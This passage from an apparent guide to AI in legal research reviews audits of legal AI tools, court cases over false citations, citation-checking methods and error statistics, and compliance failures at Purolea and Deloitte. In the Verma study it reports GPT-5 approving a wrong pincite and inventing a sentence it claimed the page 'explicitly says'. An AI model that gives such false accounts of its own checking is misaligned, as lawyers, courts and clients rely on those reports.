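| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 181 |
| STARA, after corrections to the key | 92% | 94% | 89% | 46 |

The two commercial tools had similar accuracy but failed in opposite ways. Westlaw AI found nearly every relevant provision, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. On the food stamp question it produced 21 apparent false positives, only one of which turned out to be right. In several states it had mistaken a law on deducting child support for one on food stamps. Lexis+ AI produced far fewer false positives but missed about 70% of the provisions. A lawyer can remove Westlaw's false positives by reading each statute it cites, which takes time. The Lexis list has no citations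 to check for the states it left out, so Lexis is riskier for someone worried about omissions, despite its higher accuracy.

The test conditions did not suit Westlaw AI, which accepted only 300 characters per query. Afane and colleagues had to condense the context that explained each question, and they could not test some complex questions at all. Lexis+ AI accepted 5,000 characters, but its answers depended on how many states the user asked about at once. When the researchers asked it 24 questions both as part of a full survey and in groups of three states, half of the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83% with the smaller groups. Users who have to rely on Lexis+ AI would do better to ask about a few states at a time.

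The Department's compilation, which served as the answer key, also had errors. When Afane and colleagues checked STARA's 181 apparent false positives against the statutes, 135 were real provisions that the Department's attorneys had missed. For example, the Department had recorded that California forgives overpaid benefits only in cases of financial hardship, but the statute also allows forgiveness on grounds of fairness or where the employer induced the overpayment. An expert compilation can have gaps, as a model's answer can, and an audit scored against an incomplete compilation will count some correct answers as errors.

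The corrected 92% is not comparable with the figures for Westlaw and Lexis because Afane and colleagues reviewed all of STARA's false positives but only a sample of those from the commercial tools. In that sample, 7 of 9 apparent errors by STARA were correct answers, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI. A full correction would not necessarily help the commercial tools, because some of their answers that were marked right would become wrong. On a question about support for unemployed people who start a business, the Department had missed five states. Lexis+ AI had found two of them and missed the other three, so after correction it would gain two right answers and lose three.

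STARA's developers helped run the test, and Daniel Ho of Stanford worked on both this study and the one by Magesh and colleagues. The fairest comparison is therefore between the uncorrected figures of 83%, 64% and 58%. Even so, the tools used different amounts of computing. STARA needed about 3.3 hours to answer one question for fifty states when it ran one task at a time. It also searched only statutes, so it missed rules that some states had put in regulations. A compliance team using STARA would need to search regulations separately.

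### All-or-nothing grading

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), published by Vals AI in October 2026, has the strictest standard for completeness. Practising attorneys wrote 413 research questions and listed what a correct answer to each must contain, averaging 9.4 requirements per question. An answer passes only if it meets every requirement and all its cited sources check out. The researchers tested 13 general-purpose models and gave each one a web search, a search of American case law and tools for reading the results. They did not test Westlaw or Lexis.

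The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 42.9% of the questions and scored 85.4% with partial credit. One sample question shows why the two figures can differ so much. A Virginia haulage company leases two refrigerated trailers through a finance company, the cooling units fail, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt. The haulage company asks whether it can stop paying the lease. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid authorities but failed because it missed one of twelve requirements. Kimi K2.6 met all twelve but failed because it cited no authority.

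Under this rule, an answer that had an independent 85% chance of meeting each of nine requirements would meet all of them only about 23% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than that, which suggests that its omissions were concentrated in some of the answers. Across all models, about 41% of failed answers missed a requirement that the attorneys had given the highest weight, such as the central legal conclusion. In 4.3% of all runs, the answer met every requirement and failed only because a source was invalid or was not the authority it was cited as. Checking the citations would catch those failures, but most failures were in the substance.

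Search greatly improved pass rates. Every model with tools beat every model without them, and Claude Opus 4.8 passed on 8.7% of the questions without tools. More searching did not help in the same way. Claude Opus 4.8 took the fewest steps of any model, while Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and passed on 15.5%. Models did worst where they had to reconcile several authorities or compare jurisdictions. Pass rates also varied by field, from 44.2% in health law to 14.9% in family law, so a firm should check the results for its own field before the overall ranking.

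Another model, GPT-5.4, marked the answers. Drozdov and colleagues first compared its marks with those of three attorneys on 341 requirements, and it agreed with the majority 87.4% of the time. The attorneys' own agreement averaged 83.4%. Small differences between models mean little here. The gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and the runner-up, GPT-5.5, could be due to chance, and each model answered each question only once.

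As of November 5, Gemini 4 Carbon leads the live leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each with 55.29%. The leaderboard uses only the 208 questions that Vals AI keeps private, so the gap between first and second place is a single question. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 43.75% on the same set, so the best result has improved by 12 points since the models in the paper. Later releases do not always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 50.48%, below Claude Opus 5, and GPT-6 Astra is slightly below GPT-5.5. Price is also a poor guide, since Muse Spark 1.3 Max cost $0.59 per question and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $23.06 for the same score.

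### *United States v. Farris*

The audits measure answers to test questions. The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) shows what can happen when a lawyer files the output of a specialist tool. Steven Howe, a Kentucky lawyer with a 40-year career, represented John Farris at public expense in an appeal against a drug-trafficking sentence. The trial judge had increased the sentence because of Farris's leadership role. Howe had a staff member upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which produced a first draft of the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours. He prepared the reply brief the same way.

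The file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results", first made the court suspicious. The judges then found three quotations that did not appear in the cited sources. All three sources were real. One was the official commentary on the federal sentencing guidelines, and the other two were earlier Sixth Circuit decisions, which the brief also misdescribed. The brief said the court had reversed a similar sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, but the court had upheld it. In *United States v. Anthony*, the court did set aside an increase, but the issue was how to count the participants in the crime. The brief quoted *Anthony* as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone, although that defendant had conceded doing so.

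Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. The court held that citing real authorities did not excuse him. It removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal, and sent its opinion to the chief judge to consider disciplinary proceedings. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

The court's opinion of April 3, 2026, cited Magesh and colleagues' warning that tools from trusted legal technology providers can also contribute to inaccuracies. We can't tell from *Farris* how often CoCounsel makes such errors, because nobody knows how many sound briefs lawyers have prepared with it. It is also unclear from the opinion whether the software retrieved the two decisions and misread them or wrote about them without retrieving them. But the case shows that a draft from a tool with access to Westlaw can contain invented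 quotations and reversed holdings. A promise that every citation links to a real case would not have ruled out any of the errors in Howe's briefs.

### Audits of products that keep changing

Magesh and colleagues saw Lexis+ AI's answers change while they were testing it, and LexisNexis released a second generation of the product soon after they finished. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) therefore advises caution with the study. It notes that the study does not cover Protégé, which LexisNexis released in January 2025, or the version of CoCounsel that Westlaw released in August 2025. The criticism is right about the numbers. The 17% and 33% error rates are for products that the vendors have since replaced, and nobody should quote them as the rates for current products.

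The replacements are not necessarily reliable. The Lexis survey function that missed 70% of the provisions was part of Protégé, and Howe's office acquired CoCounsel in August 2025. The kinds of error have also changed less than the error rates. Magesh and colleagues found tools confusing a holding with its opposite in 2024, and the Sixth Circuit found the same error in a brief in 2026.

Vendors test their current products. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a review in which attorneys assessed CoCounsel Legal on 50 complex tasks from Thomson Reuters' own benchmark. Alexander works for the company. Thomson Reuters (2026) also tested its own language model, Thomson, on 53 research queries written by its own experts. It reported that access to Westlaw and its other collections made the answers more complete and better supported than those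 of leading models with open web access. Such tests are more recent than any outside audit of the same products, but the company chooses the tasks and decides what to publish. Magesh and colleagues note that vendor-driven audits of facial recognition and hiring software failed to identify serious problems.

Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argues in *From Process to Evidence* (2026) that lawyers have a duty to understand the limits of their tools but lack the evidence to do so. Existing studies measure how often a particular tool fails at a particular time, and their methods differ too much for the results to be compared. The studies also don't measure how likely a reader is to catch the failures. Williams asks for maintained benchmarks, shared measures of error, and software that lets courts and firms test tools on their own private data.

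The Legal Research Bench leaderboard meets part of this demand. Vals AI puts the same private questions to each new model, so the scores are comparable over time and developers can't train on the answers. It also licenses a separate set of 200 questions, which a vendor or a large firm could use to test a commercial product. The leaderboard has no results for Westlaw or Lexis. Until the vendors agree to regular outside tests, an audit of their products is most useful if it gives the date, the exact function and the settings, because asking about three states instead of fifty changed half of the Lexis answers.

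### A test that a firm can run itself

A firm can also measure a tool on its own kind of work. Suppose it puts sixty representative questions to the tool, and a lawyer who checks the answers finds no error. The tool's true error rate may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of sixty answers in a row without an error is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The firm can work out how high p would have to be for such a run to have only a 5% chance:

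(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

A tool with an error rate above about 5%, the upper 95% bound, would pass the test less than once in twenty attempts. The firm can therefore reasonably assume that the tool's error rate is below that bound, but not that it is below 1%.

| Questions answered without an error | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
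| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Dividing three by the number of questions gives nearly the same results. If the lawyer finds one error among the sixty answers, the upper bound rises to about 7.7%, and with two errors to about 10.1%. One error is not enough reason to reject a tool, because even a tool with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of answering all sixty questions without an error.

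Choosing the sixty questions takes more work than the calculation. They should be a random selection from the firm's recent work, since questions that a vendor suggests or a partner remembers as interesting may be easier or harder than usual. They should also cover different points of law. If all sixty were about one statute, the firm would learn little about how the tool handles the rest of its practice, and a tool that misunderstands that statute may get many of them wrong for the same reason.

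The firm should decide what counts as an error before it sees any answers. If it adopts the all-or-nothing rule of Drozdov and colleagues, it should expect failures, since even the best model on the leaderboard fails 44% of the questions. It may be more practical to count false citations, misstated rules and omissions separately, with a bound for each. To find omissions, the lawyer needs a list, written before the test, of what each answer must contain. Drozdov and colleagues spent about four attorney-hours on each question, and at that rate sixty questions would take 240 hours. A firm can save much of that time by using finished matters that its lawyers researched by hand, although the Labor Department example shows that such research can also have gaps.

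The result holds for one version of the tool and one kind of question, so the firm should keep the questions and run them again after a major update. It also describes average performance, and Williams doubts that sampling statistics can support a judgement about a particular document. The bound does not justify leaving any draft unchecked, since even a small error rate adds up in a memo that relies on many answers.

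## Checking a draft before anyone relies on it

To find the errors in a particular draft, someone has to compare it with its sources. The checks below run roughly from quickest to slowest, so that a reviewer confirms a case exists before spending time on its reasoning.

| Check | What to open | Errors it catches | Errors that still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | A case database, or the official collection of statutes or regulations | Fabricated citations | Anything wrong with a citation to a real authority |
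| Name and number match | The first page of the decision at that number | Mismatched citations, wrong courts and years | Wrong pages, quotations and holdings |
| The pincite is right | The cited page, or the cited paragraph of a regulation | Wrong pages, garbled paragraph numbers | Altered quotations, misread passages |
| The quotation is exact | The same page, with a text search | Misquotations | Accurate quotations that do not support the point |
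| The holding supports the statement | The decision itself, including its facts and outcome | Misgrounded citations, reversed holdings | Law that has changed or does not apply here |
| It is still good law for this place and date | A citator, or the version of the legislation in force on that date | Overruled cases, amended rules, law from elsewhere | Missing requirements |
| Nothing needed is missing | Fresh research, or a list of requirements drawn up from the law itself | Omissions | Whatever the fresh research also misses |

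A real case may be missing from a free database. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener for 27,949 citations from genuine appellate briefs, and 2,854 returned nothing, mostly because they used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. After a failed search, the checker should try a paid database or a law library before calling the citation fabricated. This is less of a problem in Canada, where the free database CanLII covers every court in the country. An Ontario tribunal said that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

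To check a pincite, the reader needs a copy of the decision that shows where the printed pages begin, and free copies often don't. Quotations are easier to check, and a text search is more reliable than reading. One of the pre-2022 briefs has "jurisdiction over all" where the source has "jurisdiction of all", a difference that a person reading for sense would probably miss. Brackets and line breaks can also make a search fail, so someone should read the page when it does.

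CourtListener does not show whether a decision is still good law, so that check needs a citator. For legislation, the date matters as much as the text. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports that leading models gave confident but wrong answers about recent changes in Indian statutes, such as the 2018 amendments to the Specific Relief Act.

Williams concludes that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work the tool was supposed to do. A checker can make this manageable by listing the law's requirements, exceptions and deadlines before reading the draft, because someone who reads the draft first will tend to look for what it already contains. The list should start with the authorities that bind the reader. One New York judge has called failure to follow controlling appellate decisions a major problem with AI-generated filings.

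The client's facts need checking too. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) tested models on tax reasoning problems with planted contradictions. In that test, a model asked to solve such a problem gave a confident answer despite the contradiction, but it reported the conflict when asked to check the same input. A separate request to look for inconsistencies before drafting starts is therefore worth the small effort.

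### Why a real and accurate citation can still fail

Suppose someone loses a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks a model whether they have 30 days to appeal. The model answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule exists and does set a 30-day appeal deadline, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who relied on the model's answer might give up on day 31 with almost a month left.

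In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) use this example to argue that a legal claim needs "warrant". An authority warrants a claim if it meets five conditions: it exists, supports the statement, applies in the legal context, is current on the relevant date, and has the status the writer gives it. A dissenting opinion does not warrant a statement of what the law is, even if it is quoted perfectly. Warrant depends on the context as well as the claim and the authority, so the same sentence with the same citation can be right for one client and wrong for another. If the opponent in the example had been a private company, 30 days would have been the correct starting point.

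The scheme's labels for how an authority relates to a claim are its most useful part for someone checking a draft. "Partial support" means that the source supports a narrower statement. For example, Rule 4(a)(1)(A) supports "ordinary civil appeals are due in 30 days" but not "your appeal is due in 30 days". "No address" means that the source discusses the topic but not the specific point, and "out of scope" means that it comes from the wrong place, time or stage of a case. These labels help the writer choose a repair. A writer can narrow a partly supported sentence and keep the citation, but has to find another authority for a point that the source does not address. "Unsettled" means that the courts disagree on the question, and the writer should report the disagreement. A lawyer may still argue for a change in the law if the draft marks it as an argument and discloses the authority against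 it.

Checking every sentence this way would take too long. Taranukhin and Shwartz limit these checks to consequential claims, those that would change what the reader does if they turned out to be false. They put deadlines, eligibility, choice of court and irreversible steps in the highest risk group, which is a sensible place to start when time is limited.

The evidence for the scheme is thin so far. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote 18 short answers to six questions and labelled the 42 pairs of claims and authorities in them. Every answer that applied a default rule cited a real source on the right topic, yet many of the claims lacked warrant. Because they designed the answers to show this problem, the exercise shows that a person can apply the labels but doesn't measure how often real models fail in this way. They accept that the case for measuring warrant would be weaker if it rarely changed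 how a system was judged.

### How well software finds planted errors

Models can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 excerpts, to measure how much. A thousand of the excerpts come from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers planted errors in half of those excerpts. The other 300 are mostly wrong statements of holdings, written by models and taken from *Large Legal Fictions*. In total, 1,107 of the set's 4,499 citations contain an error.

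GPT-5 did the checking as an agent, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one. It could look up a citation in CourtListener, search inside an opinion or search the web, and it kept a running record of what it had confirmed. On the 390 excerpts reserved for testing, it found 84.4% of the errors, compared with 58.2% without tools.

| Error | How the researchers planted it | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
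|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | Random numbers with the name of a reporter that does not exist | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatched citation | The name or number of another real case, changed throughout the brief | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong pincite | A page between the start of the decision and the correct page | 52.8% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced with near-synonyms | 95.2% | 78.6% |
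| Misrepresented content | A holding reworded by a model so that it was false, plus the 300 older statements | 83.2% | 60.3% |

The perfect score on fabricated citations is less impressive than it looks because one planted citation, "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", was to a reporter series that doesn't exist. ChatGPT's invented cases usually cite real reporters, so an agent has to look them up instead of spotting an impossible abbreviation.

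The work was also slow. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt and hit the 30-step limit on 29.5% of excerpts, although half of the excerpts had no more than two citations. It averaged between four and five steps per citation. At that rate, the longest brief the researchers collected, which has more than 1,000 citations, would take over 4,000 steps.

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the lack of a paid database. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers, so the agents could not confirm pincites to them. Missing cases also caused false alarms. CourtListener returned nothing for 132 correct citations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. The researchers did not run the agents on Westlaw or Lexis, so nobody knows how much a subscription would have improved the scores.

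Better access to the cited text would probably not solve the pincite problem. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave fourteen model configurations the text of the cited page and asked whether it supported the passage. The models detected 93% to 100% of the errors when Verma substituted an unrelated case. When only the page number was wrong, they detected 52% to 83% of the errors in briefs and 37% to 61% in court opinions. The page-number figures may be slightly too low, because some of the substituted pages may have supported the point by chance.

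In one example, the passage quoted a decision on how investors should read a company's statements in context, and Verma had changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which is about competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the page "explicitly says" something about context, attributing to it a sentence that is not there. GPT-5 gave this kind of explanation for about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed. A lawyer should therefore open the cited page before reading the model's reasons for approving the citation.

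An ordinary text search would have caught many of these errors. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the cited page. Telling the models to look for the exact words helped them catch more wrong pages, but it also led them to flag more correct citations. For GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, the share of wrong-page citations caught in briefs rose from 82% to 89%, while the false-alarm rate on correct citations rose from 14.4% to 21.1%.

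### Why most warnings can be false

The F1 score combines recall, here the share of errors that a checker finds, with precision, the share of its warnings that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

GPT-5's F1 score in the LePhantomCite test was 55.0%. With its recall of 84.4%, the formula gives

precision = (0.550 × 0.844) ÷ (2 × 0.844 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

Liu and colleagues report a precision of 40.8%, so about 59 of every 100 flags did not match a real error. Each flag marks a piece of text, which may be a citation, a quotation or a stated holding, and counts as right if it contains the text of a real error or lies inside it. Other systems balance precision and the share of errors found differently. Claude Code, a coding agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, reached 76.1% precision but found only 62.8% of the errors.

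Precision also depends on how common errors are. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are wrong, which is far more than in most drafts. With fewer errors to find, a checker produces fewer correct warnings, but it still raises false alarms on the good citations:

precision = (recall × share wrong) ÷ (recall × share wrong + false-alarm rate × share right)

Verma reports how often models flagged correct citations as wrong. On briefs, GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning found 82.0% of wrong pages and flagged 14.4% of correct citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 found 54.0% and flagged 5.4%. Liu and colleagues do not report this rate, but their figures imply about 40% for GPT-5 if each flag is treated as one citation. This estimate is rough because a single citation can receive several flags.

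| Share of citations that are wrong | Precision of GPT-5 agent (Liu and colleagues) | Precision of GPT-5.4 with reasoning (Verma) | Precision of Claude Opus 4.6 (Verma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41% | 65% | 77% |
| 10% | 19% | 39% | 53% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 34% |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The 5% row is close to GPT-5.1's rate of fabricated and mismatched citations in Liu and colleagues' drafting test. The columns do not rank the models, because the two studies used different planted errors and different tasks.

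A checker with low precision can still be useful. In a document with 100 citations, five of which have the wrong page, GPT-5.4 would flag about 18, four of them correctly. Opening 18 sources is much quicker than opening 100. But the model would miss one of the five errors, and a reviewer who has just dismissed 14 false alarms may be less careful with the next warning. The warnings are therefore more useful for deciding which sources to read first than for deciding which to skip.

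### When the right authority is not among the options

Checking tools often have to match a statement with one of several candidate authorities, and sometimes none is right. Demir tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to choose that case's holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the holdings was correct, and replaced the correct holding with a similar one in 1,670 of the 5,314 items.

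The six generative models, which write out their answers, still chose a holding in 38% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 86% (GPT-4o-mini) of the items that had no correct one. Demir also tested four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. The most cautious of these, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of those items. It also rejected every option in 26% of the items that did have a correct one.

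Combining the two kinds of model worked better than using one alone. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider gave the same one, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%. Unnecessary reviews, in which a person checks an item even though the correct holding was among the choices, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is about eleven extra reviews for every ten wrong citations avoided, which is worthwhile for a court filing because a wrong citation does far more harm than an unnecessary review. Reviewers would have to check more than 12.7% of items in total, because that figure excludes disagreements over items in which every holding was wrong.

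A firm can't expect the same numbers in its own work, because the test was multiple-choice, nearly a third of the items had no correct holding, and the generative models ran on low reasoning settings or none. Two models can also give the same wrong answer, as they did in many of the remaining 9.4% of items. Demir, too, concludes that the lawyer still has to read the cited sources and can use the software only to decide where to look first.

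### How well people check

Researchers have measured for decades how often pilots and doctors accept good automated advice and catch bad advice. Williams points out that nobody has comparable figures for legal drafting, so a rule that requires "careful review" relies on a check whose success rate is unknown.

The nearest evidence comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 127 law students. Law Quadrangle (2025) reports that each student did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint, with two done without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent, vLex's retrieval tool. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and productivity rose by 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks.

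The researchers also counted the false content left in the finished assignments. vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025) reports three hallucinations in work done with Vincent, four in work done without AI, and eleven in work done with o1-preview. These are small numbers for roughly 250 assignments per condition. vLex says that Vincent hallucinated "significantly less" than o1-preview, but even if the two tools were equally reliable, chance would split fourteen errors at least that unevenly about 6% of the time. The counts also depend on both how many errors the tool made and how many the student failed to remove. If Vincent made few errors to begin with, the trial reveals little about how well the students could catch them.

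The researchers in the trial found that work done with AI was generally more polished and had fewer typos, which is one reason to expect supervisors to trust it too much. A supervisor who treats clumsy writing as a sign of careless research will get less warning from an AI-assisted draft, even when nobody has opened its sources.

Law professors at Minnesota ran a second trial with about 100 students, summarised in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Students who used AI to combine several legal sources into one rule did better on that task and on a later memo that everyone wrote without AI. Finally, everyone used AI to revise that memo. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* adds that the students had 20 minutes for the revision and that the professors advise against using AI under tight time limits or when tired.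 That advice is sensible but goes beyond the experiment, which did not compare short and long deadlines, and a good writer might accept harmful changes even with more time.

Lawyers often blame a lack of time for not checking AI-generated citations properly. Liu and colleagues cite three cases from 2025 and 2026, including *Kaur v. Desso*, in which lawyers gave this reason. Lawyers facing a penalty have an incentive to make excuses, so their explanation is weak evidence of the cause. Experience may also matter. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had already come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. But the students were describing their own habits, and those who check more may simply find more fabrications.

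### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the more efficiently lawyers produce text with AI, the more they have to verify by hand, so the net value is often negligible. Yuvaraj reasons that a model's output is not reliable enough to use unchecked, and that lawyers' duties of honesty to clients and courts require them to check it. Above the Law agrees, arguing that legal mistakes are too serious for anything less than a thorough check.

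The argument depends on how much extra checking time AI adds. Suppose AI cuts the time for writing a brief with twenty citations from ten hours to six. Twelve extra minutes of checking per citation would use up the whole saving, and reading a long decision properly can easily take longer than that. But a lawyer who writes a brief without AI also has to find and read the cases, and that reading is already part of the ten hours. The paradox is therefore most convincing for a lawyer who would otherwise have relied on authorities they already knew and now has to check unfamiliar ones that a model picked.

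Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) correctly objects that Yuvaraj offers no new empirical evidence, and Yuvaraj calls the claim a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Trials with students suggest the opposite. Schwarcz and colleagues found large productivity gains with tools from 2024. An earlier trial with GPT-4, reported in Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz's *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found large gains in speed but only slight and inconsistent gains in quality. Neither trial settles the question, because the students did as much checking as they thought the exercise needed and no judge was going to read their work. A fair test would require every participant to verify each citation to the standard of a court filing and would include that time in the total.

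The answer also depends on the task and the form of the output. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) distinguishes low-stakes work, where checking takes little effort, from core legal work, where it takes a lot. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints, some with passages highlighted by AI. The highlighting cut the time for the task by 30%. A highlighted complaint needs less checking than a summary because the reader is already looking at the source. The remaining danger is that the software fails to highlight something important.

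Even if checking is worth the time, people may not do it. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers keep checking because courts have made the penalty for not checking outweigh the burden of checking. The evidence only partly supports this. More than half of the court matters in the public tracker that *Commit or Abstain?* cites date from 2026, so the threat of a penalty has not stopped the problem, although the number of lawyers and litigants who use AI has also grown. The threat also works only where someone is likely to find the error, so it encourages people to check briefs more than a company's internal procedures.

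## Preparing compliance documents and regulatory advice

Compliance documents state how an organisation meets its legal duties. Examples include a factory's written procedures, a company's privacy assessment and a consultant's review of a government computer system. Other people usually act on these documents straight away, with no opposing lawyer to look for faults.

The worst errors in this work are often omissions, which are likely because people ask only for what they know they need. A lawyer who asks for cases on a point already knows the point, but someone who asks a model for a production record may not know that the law also requires a test, and nothing in the request would lead the model to mention it. Research tools can also omit relevant law. The Lexis survey function, for example, missed about 70% of the relevant state provisions.

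### The FDA's warning letter to Purolea

Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, made homeopathic drug products, including remedies for shingles and genital herpes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected the plant from October 28 to 30, 2025. The inspection led to *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), an FDA warning letter dated April 2. The letter contains the agency's allegations, not a court's ruling. However, the firm had 15 working days to answer, and the FDA can follow up with seizures or an injunction.

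The firm told the inspectors that it had used AI agents to help comply with FDA rules. The agents wrote procedures, specifications (the limits a product must meet) and master production records (the instructions for making each batch). The inspectors found that the firm had distributed its products without first validating its manufacturing process, that is, showing that the process reliably yields products of the intended quality. When the inspectors raised this, the firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

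The FDA applied existing manufacturing rules rather than a special rule about AI. It cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations that requires a drug maker's quality control unit to approve or reject the procedures and specifications that affect its products. The firm had not reviewed the AI-written documents for accuracy and compliance, and the FDA treated that failure as a violation without pointing to a false statement in any of them. It cited section 211.100 for the missing validation. If the firm resumes production and uses AI again, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear the output.

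The AI findings take up only a small part of the letter.

| Finding | Law cited | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Insects, filth, leaves and clutter, and a loading door that opened production to the outside | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 501(a)(2)(A) | None stated |
| No microbiological tests on finished products | 21 CFR 211.165(b) | None stated |
| Inadequate tests on ingredients, including some at risk of dangerous contamination | 21 CFR 211.84 | None stated |
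| No proper oversight of procedures, batch records and production controls | 21 CFR 211.22 and 211.100(a) | None stated |
| No adequate review of AI-written specifications, procedures and records | 21 CFR 211.22(c) | Direct |
| No process validation before distribution | 21 CFR 211.100 | The firm said its AI agent never mentioned the duty |
| Sale of the shingles and herpes remedies without FDA approval | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 505(a) | None stated |

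The firm tolerated insects in its plant, and better documents would not have solved problems like that, so the letter is poor evidence that AI made the products unsafe. The only evidence about the omission is the firm's own explanation, which shifts the blame, and the FDA published none of the prompts. Outsiders can't tell whether the firm asked the AI what it had to do before selling a drug and got an incomplete answer, or only asked for documents. The explanation did not excuse the firm in either case.

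Purolea had stopped production by the time of the letter, but unexpired products were still on the market, and the FDA asked how the firm would verify that they met their specifications. A judge can ignore a brief with false citations, but a manufacturer that learns late that it missed a regulatory requirement has to deal with everything it has already shipped.

### Deloitte's review of Australia's welfare penalties

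Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is the rules and computer system that the government uses to penalise unemployed people who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine whether the system worked as intended. The job cost about A$440,000 and included comparing the computer code with the legislation. Deloitte delivered a short statement in June 2025 and a full report on July 4. Deloitte warned in its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) that only the Australian Government should rely on the document.

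The government did so quickly. In an internal minute of July 21, DEWR officials wrote that a taskforce was combining recommendations from several reviews into one strategy, and listed the themes of Deloitte's recommendations. A month later, a journalist asked the department about references to works that did not exist.

#### The check before publication

The department had looked at the footnotes before publication. Emails released by DEWR show that on July 1 an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve formatting issues. Nine were broken links, most caused by a stray space in the address, and three concerned page numbers. The official did not present the list as a check of the sources, and the timetable left Deloitte one day to make changes and another to deliver the report.

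Testing links won't catch an invented source that is cited without one. Six footnotes in the published report cited *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, a book attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she never wrote. Each footnote gave exact page numbers, but none had a link. According to Newsday, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, told reporters he knew at once that the book was either invented by AI or "the world's best kept secret".

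Rudge then looked at the report's treatment of *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on "robodebt", the government's earlier automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts. The department forwarded his findings to Deloitte on August 27. His findings and the department's notes on the references together describe most of the kinds of citation error found in court filings.

| In Deloitte's documents | What the checkers found | Kind of error |
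|---|---|---|
| A quotation from "Justice Davis" at paragraphs 25 and 26 of *Amato* | Justice Davies's orders contain neither the words nor the paragraphs | Misquotation |
| A quotation at paragraph 30 | The words are in paragraph 9 | Wrong pincite |
| *Amato* cited as "[2021] FCA 1019" | The number belongs to a migration case, *CKL21 v Minister for Home Affairs* | Mismatched citation |
| An article by "Michael A Vasarhelyi and Miklos A Alles" | The writers are Miklos A. Vasarhelyi and Michael G. Alles | Garbled citation |
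| A speech by "Justice Natalie Cujes Perry" | There is a Justice Perry and a Dr Natalie Cujes, but the checker could not find the speech | Garbled or fabricated citation |
| Sections 42UC to 42UO of the Social Security (Administration) Act | The checker found no such sections | Fabricated or garbled citation |

The missing sections matter most because Deloitte's job was to compare a computer system with social security law, and the citation is to the main Act that governs the system. Someone should also have questioned the date in the *Amato* number, because the judge made the orders in November 2019.

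#### How the errors got in

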